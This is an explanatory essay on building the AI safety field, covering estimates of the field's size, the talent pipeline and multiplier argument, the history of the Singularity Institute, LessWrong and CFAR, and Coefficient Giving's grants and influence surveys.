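# Building the AI safety field by supporting allied organisations and training new people

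## What field-building is and how it is supposed to help

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the main dangers. AI systems might escape human control, a small group might use them to seize and keep power, and malicious people might use them to design biological weapons or attack computer networks.

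Most organisations in the field do direct work, meaning research, policy, engineering or advocacy aimed at the problem itself. Others do field-building, which means trying to increase the number, skill or effectiveness of the people working on the problem. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, calls this capacity-building. A field-builder might teach students, or might found a research group, fund it or rent it an office. An allied organisation is a separately run group that gets this kind of help because its work is expected to serve the supporter's cause. It need not share the supporter's whole mission.

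### Who works in the field, and how many

Technical researchers in AI safety study how to train systems that behave as intended, how to interpret what happens inside a neural network, and how to test models for dangerous abilities. Non-technical staff work on regulation, forecasting and public campaigns. Both groups work in non-profits, universities, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models.

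People in AI safety form a fairly distinct community. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises, found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. A mostly separate community studies AI ethics, which deals more with issues such as bias and discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one community or the other.

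The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It puts the field at about 400 full-time equivalents (two people working half time make one) in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025, 600 of them technical and 500 non-technical. McAleese listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and made what McAleese calls an intuitive guess at the size of each, based on its staff page, LinkedIn presence and published output. Curves fitted to the results give yearly growth of 21% in technical staff and roughly 30% in non-technical staff.

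The total is probably too low. McAleese credited Anthropic with 40 technical safety staff and Google DeepMind with 30, but one reader replied that DeepMind's team alone had passed 40. McAleese also conceded that the count may miss many people at such companies who work on safety part of the time. The same goes for academics who do relevant work in a department with no safety label. Another reader noticed that the figures for past years had risen between the 2022 and 2025 versions, and inferred that the current technical number might really be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. That inference is shaky because the 2025 version assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which by itself inflates the figures for early years. There is also some overcounting, since 38 of the "technical" staff belong to MATS and Constellation, which mainly run a fellowship and a shared research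 centre respectively.

Publication counts also point to a larger field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers accepted in 2020 at the conferences it covers, and 1,282 in 2025. A paper usually has several authors, and it seems unlikely that 600 people at named organisations wrote most of them.

Figures from 2026 are higher but rougher. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan, chief executive of the training organisation BlueDot Impact, spoke of "something like two to three thousand people" working full time on making AI go well. 80,000 Hours estimates "only a few thousand". Benjamin Todd, its co-founder, put the number working on misalignment (AI systems whose goals differ from what people intended) at "thousands rather than tens of thousands". None of them gives a headcount that others could check, so the gap between 1,100 and 3,000 should not be read as a year's growth. At McAleese's growth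 rates, 1,100 people would have become about 1,400. The rest of the difference presumably comes from which people are included. That choice also matters in an older estimate. Benjamin Hilton's *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* (2023) gave 400 people working directly on the problem, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, and about 800 more in complementary roles.

The field has only a few thousand people on any of these counts, so one good programme could visibly change its size. This is a large part of field-building's appeal.

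### Forms of support and the talent pipeline

Money is the most obvious thing to give. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to team member Asya Bergal in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Small grants to individuals can matter too. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that "there was no excuse anymore" once a personal grant had removed his worries about money and a stable career.

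A supporter can also create the organisation it would like to support. Sometimes a project starts inside a parent organisation, uses its legal status and staff, and later becomes independent. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* describes another route, in which BlueDot picks a neglected problem, interviews experts about it, and then looks for an experienced entrepreneur to take it on. BlueDot first tried this with stockpiling protective masks for a pandemic, a problem it knew fewer than ten people were working on full time. BlueDot is best known for AI courses, but it justifies this biosecurity project by arguing that engineered pathogens are one of the earlier ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

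Field-building also includes help other than money. An established group can lend staff to a young one, handle its accounts and hiring, or advise its founders. *Building the field of AI safety* lists career advice, conferences, university groups, public communication, and shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where people from different organisations meet and hear about job openings. It also says that university groups can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, but easily fall apart without strong organisers.

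Training is the form of field-building that reaches the most people, and it now follows a recognisable sequence called the talent pipeline. Newcomers first meet the subject through a book, a video, a friend or a student group, then take an introductory course or join a reading group, usually part time. A smaller number win places on a bootcamp or fellowship, where they work for some weeks or months under an experienced mentor and produce something they can show to an employer. They then take a first job, and some later mentor others or start an organisation. By Bergal's account, Adam Kaufman followed this sequence closely. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society, met the head of Redwood Research (a non-profit laboratory) at one of the society's retreats, did the MATS fellowship at Redwood, and stayed on as an employee.

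The pipeline suits students better than people in mid-career. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* calls fellowships the main way in and points out that established professionals can hardly be expected to quit their jobs and take a large pay cut for three months with nothing certain afterwards. The pipeline also narrows sharply near the end, when people apply for jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post.

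### The multiplier argument

The usual argument for running courses instead of doing research is the multiplier argument, which holds that an able person does more good by bringing several able people into a field than by working in it. In Bergal's version, you can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for a whole career. Persuading the friend nearly doubles your lifetime contribution.

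Bergal notes that this depends on two premises. One concerns how good your own direct work would have been. The other concerns how easily you can bring in people of similar ability. A little algebra shows how they interact. Suppose a year of your direct work is worth *d*. In a year of field-building you bring in *n* people who would not otherwise have come, each of whom stays for *T* years and does work worth *r* a year. Field-building is the better choice when

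*n* × *T* × *r* > *d*.

To use invented numbers, if your recruits are as good as you are and stay for twenty years, one recruit makes up for twenty years you spend on field-building instead of research. If you are five times as productive as a typical recruit, and recruits stay for five years, you need one a year to break even. The argument for field-building is therefore strongest for good organisers whose research would have been ordinary, and weakest for the few researchers whom nobody can match.

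Bergal concludes from it that many of the people whom safety organisations only just decide to hire, including at Anthropic's safety teams and the UK's AI Security Institute, could found or help to lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there. When Bergal asked Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, about this, Shlegeris did not know how many of them had the ability, but thought that those who did should strongly consider it. Bergal's support for the second premise comes largely from Coefficient Giving's surveys and interviews with people already in the field or likely to join it, which provide little evidence about the people whom field-building efforts failed to reach.

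People disagree about the length of a career, *T*. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and so favoured starting to put less effort into the early stages of the pipeline. Another answered that very little of the field's effect comes from research. A third reported that newcomers often do useful work within a year, so most recruiting is worthwhile even if little time remains, though high-school programmes are a partial exception. The first commenter's objection seems to me too strong for policy and communication work, as that commenter granted, but it does mean that the simple version of the argument can't assume a recruit will contribute for a whole career.

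Recruits also give up the work they would otherwise have done. A commenter asked why someone with ten years' experience in public health or feeding the homeless should move to AI safety at all. The inequality above sets the value of this forgone work at zero, which may be nearly right for a student with no settled plans but not for an accomplished doctor.

### Counting net additions

The inequality is hard to apply because *n*, the number of people who would not otherwise have entered the field, is hard to estimate. Programmes usually publish a placement rate, the share of their alumni who work in the field at some later date. Estimating *n* from that rate requires two corrections.

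Some alumni would have entered the field without the programme. The correction for this is a matter of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. And some of the jobs that alumni take would have gone to someone equally good, which is the problem of replaceability. Putting the two together gives

net additions = placements × the chance that the person would not otherwise have entered × the chance that the job would not otherwise have been filled as well.

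Suppose a hypothetical programme has 100 participants, and 80 of them find jobs in the field. Of those 80, 20 would not have entered the field without the programme. Half of the jobs those 20 took would otherwise have gone to someone just as good. The programme therefore adds a net 10 people to the field, although it can truthfully advertise an 80% placement rate.

A second invented programme places only 40 of its 100 participants, but half of those 40 would not otherwise have entered the field. With the same replaceability, it also produces 10. The comparison matters because a programme that admits people who have already published safety research and decided on the career will raise its placement rate but probably lower its counterfactual share.

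Both corrections are hard to estimate. Alumni can only guess what they would have done otherwise, and controlled studies are lacking. The evidence on replaceability conflicts. One hiring manager quoted in *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely saw at least 20 candidates a round who appeared qualified to advance, which suggests that a close runner-up is often available. But posts stayed open for months, and some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Other employers found that candidates with impressive CVs did poorly once they had to do the work. The chance that a job would otherwise have gone unfilled, or been filled badly, must vary a great deal between roles, so a single figure of one half leaves out important differences.

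The formula also leaves out several benefits. A programme may bring someone into the field earlier. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. A programme may also steer someone who would have entered the field anyway towards a more suitable job. Some participants create jobs, so a single founder can add more than many ordinary placements. Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and McAleese counted 19 full-time equivalents there in 2025.

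Employers also benefit, because a fellowship lets them judge candidates on months of observed work rather than on a CV that, by one account, gets 30 seconds of attention. But five of the people interviewed about hiring described screening questions that favour candidates who have attended the right events and programmes. Where employers treat a fellowship as a sign of membership, it may change which able applicant gets the job without adding anything to the field.

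The programme also uses resources, including the time of staff and mentors who could have been doing direct work. A net gain of ten people looks good if five people gave up a year to produce it, but much less so if fifty did.

### How support can miss its purpose

Field-building can also do harm. Bergal mentions efforts that misrepresent the field's ideas to a broad audience, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make matters worse. But she thinks the good has substantially outweighed the bad.

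A slower kind of failure is mission drift, in which an organisation's activity gradually comes to serve something other than its stated purpose. In indirect work it can take four forms:

- The supporter's attention moves to the ally, until looking after the ally crowds out the problem that justified the support.
- The supporter bends the ally to its own purpose, so that the ally loses the independence or the wider mission that made it worth supporting.
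- A measurable proxy, such as course completions or placements, replaces the goal it was meant to track.
- The people trained go on to work that adds to the risk, for instance by making AI systems more capable.

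## The Singularity Institute, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality

One of the earliest attempts at field-building in AI safety came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had set out to do research but could not find enough people for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission at first was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "friendly AI" to mean one whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

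The AI safety field was very small for most of its first decade. Anna Salamon, who joined it in 2008, recalls in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that maybe five full-time equivalents, spread over about twenty people, were then working on existential risk from AI. One full-time recruit would have enlarged the field by about a fifth.

### Rationality first, AI afterwards

The institute had tried to find people by writing about AI. In a comment on Joshua Fox's *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a short history of the institute and related organisations, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015, explained that writing about advanced technology attracted readers, but too few of them could think about the future "in non-crazy ways". Someone who assumes that high intelligence will make a machine kind, for example, will see no problem to work on. According to the *Timeline*,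 Yudkowsky himself realised only between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

Yudkowsky therefore stopped leading with AI and built a community around good thinking in general. He hoped that people who had learned to reason carefully about ordinary questions would later do so about AI. According to Muehlhauser, the institute resumed its push on AI once Yudkowsky had gathered a large group of people who could follow a particular argument about human values. The argument is that human values are complicated, and that a future shaped by a simplified version of them could lose most of what makes it worth having.

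In April 2003, before the community existed, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned plans for a book on rationality that would attract talent. The essays that eventually served this purpose appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson began writing in November 2006. According to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* article, Yudkowsky used them in March 2009 as the initial content for LessWrong, a new forum "devoted to refining the art of human rationality". The essays, known as the Sequences, deal with probability, common errors of judgement and how to change one's mind.

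This is a roundabout way to recruit. An AI safety course starts with people who already want to hear about AI. LessWrong had to interest readers in essays on bias and probability, keep them reading for hundreds of pages, convince them that clear thinking mattered most in AI, and then persuade them to donate or devote their careers to it. Most readers must have dropped out before then. Yudkowsky nevertheless reported that the institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people since he began explaining the basics.

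### The 2011 plan

In August 2011, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* set out three core strategies: to solve open research problems, to "mobilize additional human capital and other resources", and to run the organisation better. By then, LessWrong had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than 25 places.

In the plan's passage on human capital, staff were to cultivate LessWrong "as a resource for Singularity Institute". They would recruit supporters there and put research problems to its members, who had already made progress on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose). They would also post on the site to keep it active and write materials to make local meetups more fun and productive. The institute also wanted to improve critical thinking in the wider world, because it needed more critical thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation,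 and fundraising". Elsewhere, the plan describes the rationality community as "a critical source of funding and talent".

The institute also hoped to draw on communities beyond LessWrong by building closer relations with humanists, critical-thinking groups and "optimal philanthropy", a circle interested in effective giving from which effective altruism grew. It said these groups shared many of its values, were often sympathetic to its goals, and could make its funding less dependent on a few sources. The groups did not have to make AI their top priority. Staff would also look for researchers by visiting universities and mathematics and programming contests.

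In 2011 the Singularity Institute ran two rationality training programmes, a Rationality Minicamp and a Rationality Boot Camp. The plan proposed that a new organisation take over this work so that the institute could concentrate on research. Yudkowsky would also return to research, after finishing his books on rationality. The institute would still receive recruits and donations from the community, but would no longer run the activity that took the most staff time.

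In the discussion under *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), one reader asked why the same logic did not apply to the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, which drew about 1,000 people and had started to make a profit. A member of staff replied that the Summit might eventually go too, but that training was the higher priority. Another commenter suggested that this was because rationality training could, at best, grow into a self-supporting programme in every major city. The better it did, the more of the institute's attention it would absorb, and this would have drawn the institute away from its mission.

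A third commenter worried that, because many sceptics and atheists regarded the singularity as a fringe belief, a close association with it was more likely to lower the standing of rationality than to raise that of AI risk. The same worry arose again five years later, when the new organisation had to decide on its purpose.

The plan set some targets for research staff, such as two more full-time researchers if annual fundraising rose by $500,000. It set no target for how many people LessWrong should produce, which made the strategy's success hard to judge.

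### A good tactic or a distraction

The institute went ahead with both separations. It split off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in late 2012. It also sold the Summit and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University, a separate organisation that teaches people about new technologies, and then renamed itself MIRI. Fox thought the Summit had always been off-topic, because its speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. One commenter was pleased to see the Summit go and expected to donate more as a result, having found it bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the institute.

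Fox called the rationality work highly successful at bringing in smart and committed researchers and organisers, but said that as a strategy for saving humanity from AI "this second focus was a distraction". Muehlhauser replied that the focus had been quite deliberate. He agreed that the writings on AI had brought in useful people, including Fox, "but not enough of them", and added that those people were probably better thinkers for having read the Sequences as well.

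Fox largely conceded. He explained that he had stumbled on the institute's website in 2005 and had assumed that others would do the same. He now accepted that the institute had found good people far more effectively by writing about rationality.

That settled whether the tactic worked, at least between the two of them, but not whether it was worth what the institute gave up, which was mostly Yudkowsky's time. According to Fox, much of the institute's energy, and Yudkowsky's in particular, had gone into LessWrong and rationality since 2008. The institute had few researchers besides him, which weakens the multiplier argument in his case. Even so, the detour may have been worthwhile. Suppose that four years of his writing brought in three researchers who would not otherwise have come, and that each stayed for ten years. The field would gain thirty years of research for four of his, which is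 a net gain unless he was more than seven and a half times as productive as the people he recruited. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a handful of recruits could justify the detour.

Muehlhauser's claim about quality is harder to assess. He judged that the strategy had worked when people came to see why human values are difficult to specify, which was the institute's own position. The institute was therefore judging how well people thought partly by whether they agreed with it. Its recruits may well have been excellent, but neither man offered evidence beyond the people he knew.

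The separation had the intended effect on the institute, which from 2013 did less public outreach and concentrated on mathematical research into AI safety.

### What CFAR's workshops produced

CFAR's main product was a residential workshop that lasted four and a half days and cost $3,900. About 25 guests stayed in a large house with about a dozen staff and volunteers. Guests learned techniques such as the trigger-action plan, in which you decide beforehand what you will do when a particular cue occurs, and double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds. Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) puts the total for 2012–2020 at about sixty retreats of four days or longer.

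CFAR had its own staff and was officially cause-neutral, meaning that it taught people to think better whatever they cared about. But Salamon, who worked on CFAR from the beginning at Yudkowsky's suggestion, writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that a large majority of its donations in those years came from people worried about AI. She says they gave because it recruited for MIRI and, less often, for other AI safety work, or because they expected it to help in some other way. Much of its workshop income came from effective altruists who had heard that it would make them better at doing good.

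About 1,900 guests attended a programme of four and a half days or more, though Salamon notes that this figure counts some people more than once. She recalls that some guests moved to the San Francisco Bay Area or elsewhere to work at MIRI, or helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

The Future of Life Institute is the most impressive result that CFAR's supporters cite. In the comments on Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), one supporter wrote that Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, had both attended workshops before they helped to found the institute with several other alumni. They also had a part in its conference in Puerto Rico, which by this account more or less brought Elon Musk into AI safety. Another supporter added that Musk then pledged $10 million, and that CFAR had inspired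 many of the institute's volunteers.

CFAR deserves only part of the credit for this. Tallinn had already co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, so a workshop cannot have introduced him to the subject. MIRI also co-organised the conference. CFAR may still have connected the founders and supplied people to do the work, which would be a real contribution even if most of those involved were already concerned about AI.

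Neither the 2011 plan nor Salamon's later accounts gives the number of researchers who came through LessWrong or CFAR. If one attendance in fifty produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, CFAR would have added 38 people, nearly a tenth of the 400 or so that McAleese counted for 2022. At one in five hundred, it would have added about four. Either figure is consistent with CFAR having a handful of well-known alumni. Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, which asked people in the field what had influenced them, provides better evidence about the influence of Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong.

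### CFAR gives up neutrality

On 3 December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on AI safety. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Anna Salamon (2016) started from the premise that general AI, if anyone ever built it, would be "an enormously big deal". She argued that work on the problem was limited more by how well people reasoned together than by how many of them endorsed AI safety. CFAR had found no highly competent group that had the problem under control, but it had met AI students, researchers and project managers who cared about it, as well as effective altruists choosing careers and rationality enthusiasts. CFAR would try to improve how these people thought, alone and together.

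This argument differs from the usual case for a talent pipeline because it rests more on the quality of a small group's thinking than on the group's size. Salamon also wanted a simple mission that outsiders could understand, and compared the change to the one Muehlhauser had brought about at the Singularity Institute. That month, in a discussion of Stephanie Zolayvar's (2016) post on CFAR's change of mission, Salamon suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted that she had not yet worked out how to say it clearly.

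Several people who approached Salamon in the following days agreed with her about AI and wanted CFAR to stay neutral for that reason. A neutral organisation could attract people whom an AI safety organisation would put off. One commenter described CFAR's old appeal as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk) and doubted that the second half would work without the first. Another thought it would be an improvement if those who still came were more relevant to AI safety.

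A lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first minicamps in 2011 made a more searching objection in the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. If CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialised mainly with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to discover and teach only ways of reasoning that supported this conclusion. Students would get a stunted set of tools, and CFAR would miss techniques that only people with different kinds of minds would think of. These problems would be hard to notice, because laypeople have no measure of progress on AI risk that they can check the way they can check global temperature records. If CFAR also trained all the experts, few people would be left who could tell it that it was failing.

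The lawyer objected to CFAR devoting all of its effort to seminars for AI researchers, but not to the seminars themselves, which by the lawyer's estimate already took up about half. The change might mean four such seminars a quarter instead of two, which the lawyer considered a smaller gain than the loss of outside ideas. A supporter of the change replied that the main benefit would be better coordination, rather than more seminars. The supporter argued that people can make plans that depend on one another if everyone in the group knows that the others are committed to AI safety, and that they can't do this while CFAR presents itself as neutral. The supporter did not try to quantify this benefit.

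Someone else doubted that general training in reasoning would help AI experts at all. They argued that knowledge of a subject usually matters more than general thinking skills, so if AI safety needs philosophy, AI experts should work with philosophers, as doctors do in medical ethics. A defender of CFAR responded with the example of Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who helped to identify the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. His own team expected to finish a textbook on judgement in about two years. It took eight more years, although a colleague had told them that about 40% of similar teams never finished and that none had taken less than seven years. The story shows that clever, well-informed people still make this mistake, but the sceptic replied that it also counts against CFAR, because if Kahneman could not apply his own discovery, a workshop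 may not teach others to. Another commenter objected that knowing about the fallacy could still reduce it. That is a reasonable point, but nobody in the exchange had measurements of how much CFAR's teaching reduced such errors.

Two donors in the same thread said they were withdrawing. One disliked the new focus and would probably end a modest annual gift. The other had long suspected CFAR of favouring particular causes, would now not give "even 1 cent", and offered to fund a neutral replacement more generously than CFAR. The direct loss was probably minor, because their gifts were small and CFAR's main donors cared about AI. But CFAR had lost the second donor's trust before the announcement, because its neutrality did not seem genuine.

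Salamon accepted part of this criticism. She said CFAR was too small to spread its efforts evenly over all causes, but it would try to give participants all the information they would want, including information that pointed away from its own conclusions, and to introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint. She also proposed that CFAR should do nothing that would work less well if participants knew the reasoning behind it. In a footnote she admitted that she had "goofed this up historically", most notably with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation.

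CFAR seems to have come to serve MIRI's purpose, though there is little sign that anyone pushed it to. MIRI did not need to give orders, because CFAR's leader already cared most about AI and CFAR's donors were paying for recruits. CFAR's formal independence did little to protect its wider mission.

### Closure and return

CFAR continued to run workshops for AI specialists alongside its regular ones, including some jointly with MIRI. One issue of CFAR's *May Newsletter* invited computer scientists to apply whether or not they knew anything about AI risk, and reported that material from these workshops was being incorporated into the main course. Regular activity stopped in 2020. A statement in *How is it going with CFAR* described the organisation as "on sabbatical" and undecided between online workshops, mentoring and helping other groups. CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic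 in autumn 2022, but held no further mainline workshops until November 2025.

Salamon had meanwhile come to think that efforts to get large numbers of people to adopt a shared outlook were useless in predictable ways, and that she had done too much of this in her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, she writes that she had been frightened about AI all the time, and that she was most interested in guests who might do good AI safety work, give money, or spread the community's culture. She was too tired to take much notice of people with other skills or ways of working. Other staff made similar judgements, and the alumni community became narrower as a result.

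This is close to what the lawyer predicted in 2016. But Salamon is describing the whole period from 2012 to 2020, and CFAR was officially neutral for the first four of those years, so her account does not show that the change of focus was to blame. If anything, it suggests that the official policy mattered less than the aims of the people in charge.

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was for a long time its curriculum director, wrote in a comment on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending the new workshops. In his experience, certain staff members did not reliably put participants' interests first and had other agendas, often unstated. He thought more than 95% of participants had had no problem as a result. He gave no details, and another commenter complained that this made the accusation impossible to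 answer. Other former instructors welcomed the return of the workshops.

The new CFAR no longer recruits for AI safety, and asks people to come only if the workshops interest them. It has therefore given up its main reasons for being funded. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months, and wanted roughly $200,000 more in donations to reach the end of 2026 comfortably. The November workshop lost about $28,400. If the new approach cannot pay for itself, Salamon intends to close CFAR rather than return to the old approach.

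She had expected to hold about four mainline workshops in 2026. By June CFAR had held one, in Texas in January, and then announced another in the Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October. The announcement, *Upcoming CFAR workshop September 30th to October 4th SF Bay* (2026), describes the workshop as something like "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists".

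## Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving: a funder builds the field

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gives away $150 million a year, and no other funder of field-building in AI safety comes close. In an average half-day of 2025, it gave away about as much as CFAR still needed to raise for the whole of 2026. The team has 11 staff, a third of the people who make AI grants at Coefficient. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to fund them. The organisation was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and much of the evidence about this work dates from before then.

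### Lessons from older fields

While AI safety was still tiny, Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run the Singularity Institute, studied for Open Philanthropy how philanthropists had built up other young fields. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety as it stood in mid-2016. He concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and student clubs, and that "those methods often work".

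Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that few doctors wanted to spend time on, and foundations paid theologians and philosophers to work on them at new centres. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser thinks $10–20 million of early funding played a major part, but also that the funders "got lucky". The American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience for decades, so the bioethicists faced little competition.

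Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom) hardly grew. Their advocates sought publicity before they had done much science, and they were rude about the cryobiologists and chemists they needed to recruit. Those scientists then shut them out. Muehlhauser stresses that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. Still, AI safety faces a similar risk, because it has to recruit machine-learning researchers while telling them that their work is dangerous.

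The American conservative legal movement is an example of funders changing strategy. Its first public-interest law firms relied on local businessmen, who tended to drop their principles when state intervention suited them. A 1980 report advised conservative foundations to stop funding activities that were easy to measure but achieved little, and to compete for ideas and young lawyers in the universities. Many did, with great success.

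These histories are only weak evidence for the obvious methods. Muehlhauser needed cases with good written sources, which favours fields that grew large enough to have historians, and he studied every case except bioethics fairly quickly. Some of the successful fields also had advantages that a foundation can't supply. He suggests that neoliberal economics spread mainly because its policies benefited big business, which could afford to promote them, but AI safety has no such constituency.

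### What the team funds

The team now funds nearly all of the obvious methods of building the field. Coefficient Giving's open call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, offers money for training and mentoring, events, discussion groups, career advice, shared offices, and writing or video about AI risk. Both individuals and organisations may apply, and most applicants can expect a decision within three months. The programme is unlikely to fund a laboratory's general research, but it might fund a workshop the laboratory hosts.

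In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal names the team's biggest grantees, including the MATS fellowship, the Centre for Effective Altruism, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, the Constellation and LISA offices, the journalism programme Tarbell, and events run by the research non-profit FAR.AI. She considers programmes and events a safer choice than writing or video for most people who want to build the field. A few authors reach a huge audience and most reach hardly anyone, whereas a retreat can change careers without being exceptionally good. She guesses that meeting professionals and other people at the same stage turns a career change from an abstract idea into a real option.

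Besides taking applications, grantmakers identify something the field lacks and look for a founder to build it. In January 2026 Coefficient Giving's AI governance team closed its open call, the *Request for Proposals*, to give staff more time for these searches.

### Two surveys of what changed people's careers

The team's main evidence that this spending works comes from two surveys it ran itself. For the first, in autumn 2020, staff asked advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to nominate people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. Advisers were to name someone only if keeping that person in the field was worth giving up a $150,000 donation to the adviser's second-favourite organisation. The team invited 242 people and offered each $200 for a survey that probably took about three hours. Of those invited, 217 answered.

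Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, then chose the four most important items. The instructions were to look beyond effective altruism. Their 867 answers ranged from medical school to "my mom", and nearly half clearly involved effective altruism or related communities. Respondents rated 34 named organisations, authors and meeting places only afterwards, on a scale from hindering them a lot to helping them a lot.

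Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that no single influence received even a tenth of the total credit. Staff had thought beforehand that the pattern might be much more uneven, with a few efforts having over a hundred times the effect of the rest. Personal contact mattered a good deal, with specific people receiving about 30% of the credit on one measure of the largest influences. Organisations received 40%, books and other writing 15%, and groups and forums 10%. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of all the credit that went to groups.

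The 2023 survey covered 329 people, including staff of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team again asked for the top four influences without suggesting any. Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The table shows some of the answers.

| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | Share | People |
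|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global or EAGx conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

More people named Yudkowsky than any other writer, which supports the Singularity Institute's belief that his essays would recruit people. CFAR is missing from the published list, which includes influences with as few as five mentions. In 2020, CFAR and LessWrong had come just below the leading group, and respondents were more likely to report bad experiences with rationalist organisations and writings than with others. CFAR's absence in 2023 is weak evidence against the influence of its workshops, since that survey mainly measured effects from 2020 to 2022, when CFAR had largely stopped running them.

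Both surveys contain much less information about failures. Rose concedes that the 2020 data are mainly success stories, with hardly anything about people who started down the path and left it. In 2023, 82 people credited a university group, but the survey doesn't show how many students attended one and lost interest or were put off. The success rate would be about 4% if those groups had reached 2,000 students, but 0.2% if they had reached 40,000.

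The way the team found its respondents probably raised the scores of its grantees. Some names in 2023 came from field-building organisations, and someone found through a fellowship's alumni list is likely to mention the fellowship. Some of the advisers in 2020 worked for organisations that the survey asked about. Respondents also knew that a major funder was asking, and in 2020 it could see who gave each answer. The team suggested mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's own score in that survey, but politeness towards the funder could just as easily have raised the scores of the organisations it supports.

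Another problem with the 60% figure is that the team supports so much field-building that almost any programme people remember fondly will be one of its grantees. Their answers suggest that the programme mattered to them, but do not show that it needed the grant.

The results are also old. Bergal warns against treating them as a guide to what works best now, partly because newcomers used to arrive through effective altruism and now more often encounter AI safety directly. The results also disadvantage programmes that were new at the time. MATS was so new in 2022 that its six mentions are a poor measure of its later influence.

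Even honest respondents can't divide the credit among their influences. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about a Harry Potter novel by Yudkowsky that he read at 14, a summer camp, Cambridge's effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours, three internships, and a mentor at Anthropic. He had nearly accepted a job in finance. Several of these influences may have been necessary. If five were, the people behind each could truthfully claim to have added one researcher to the field, but a funder that paid for all five would have gained only one researcher in total.

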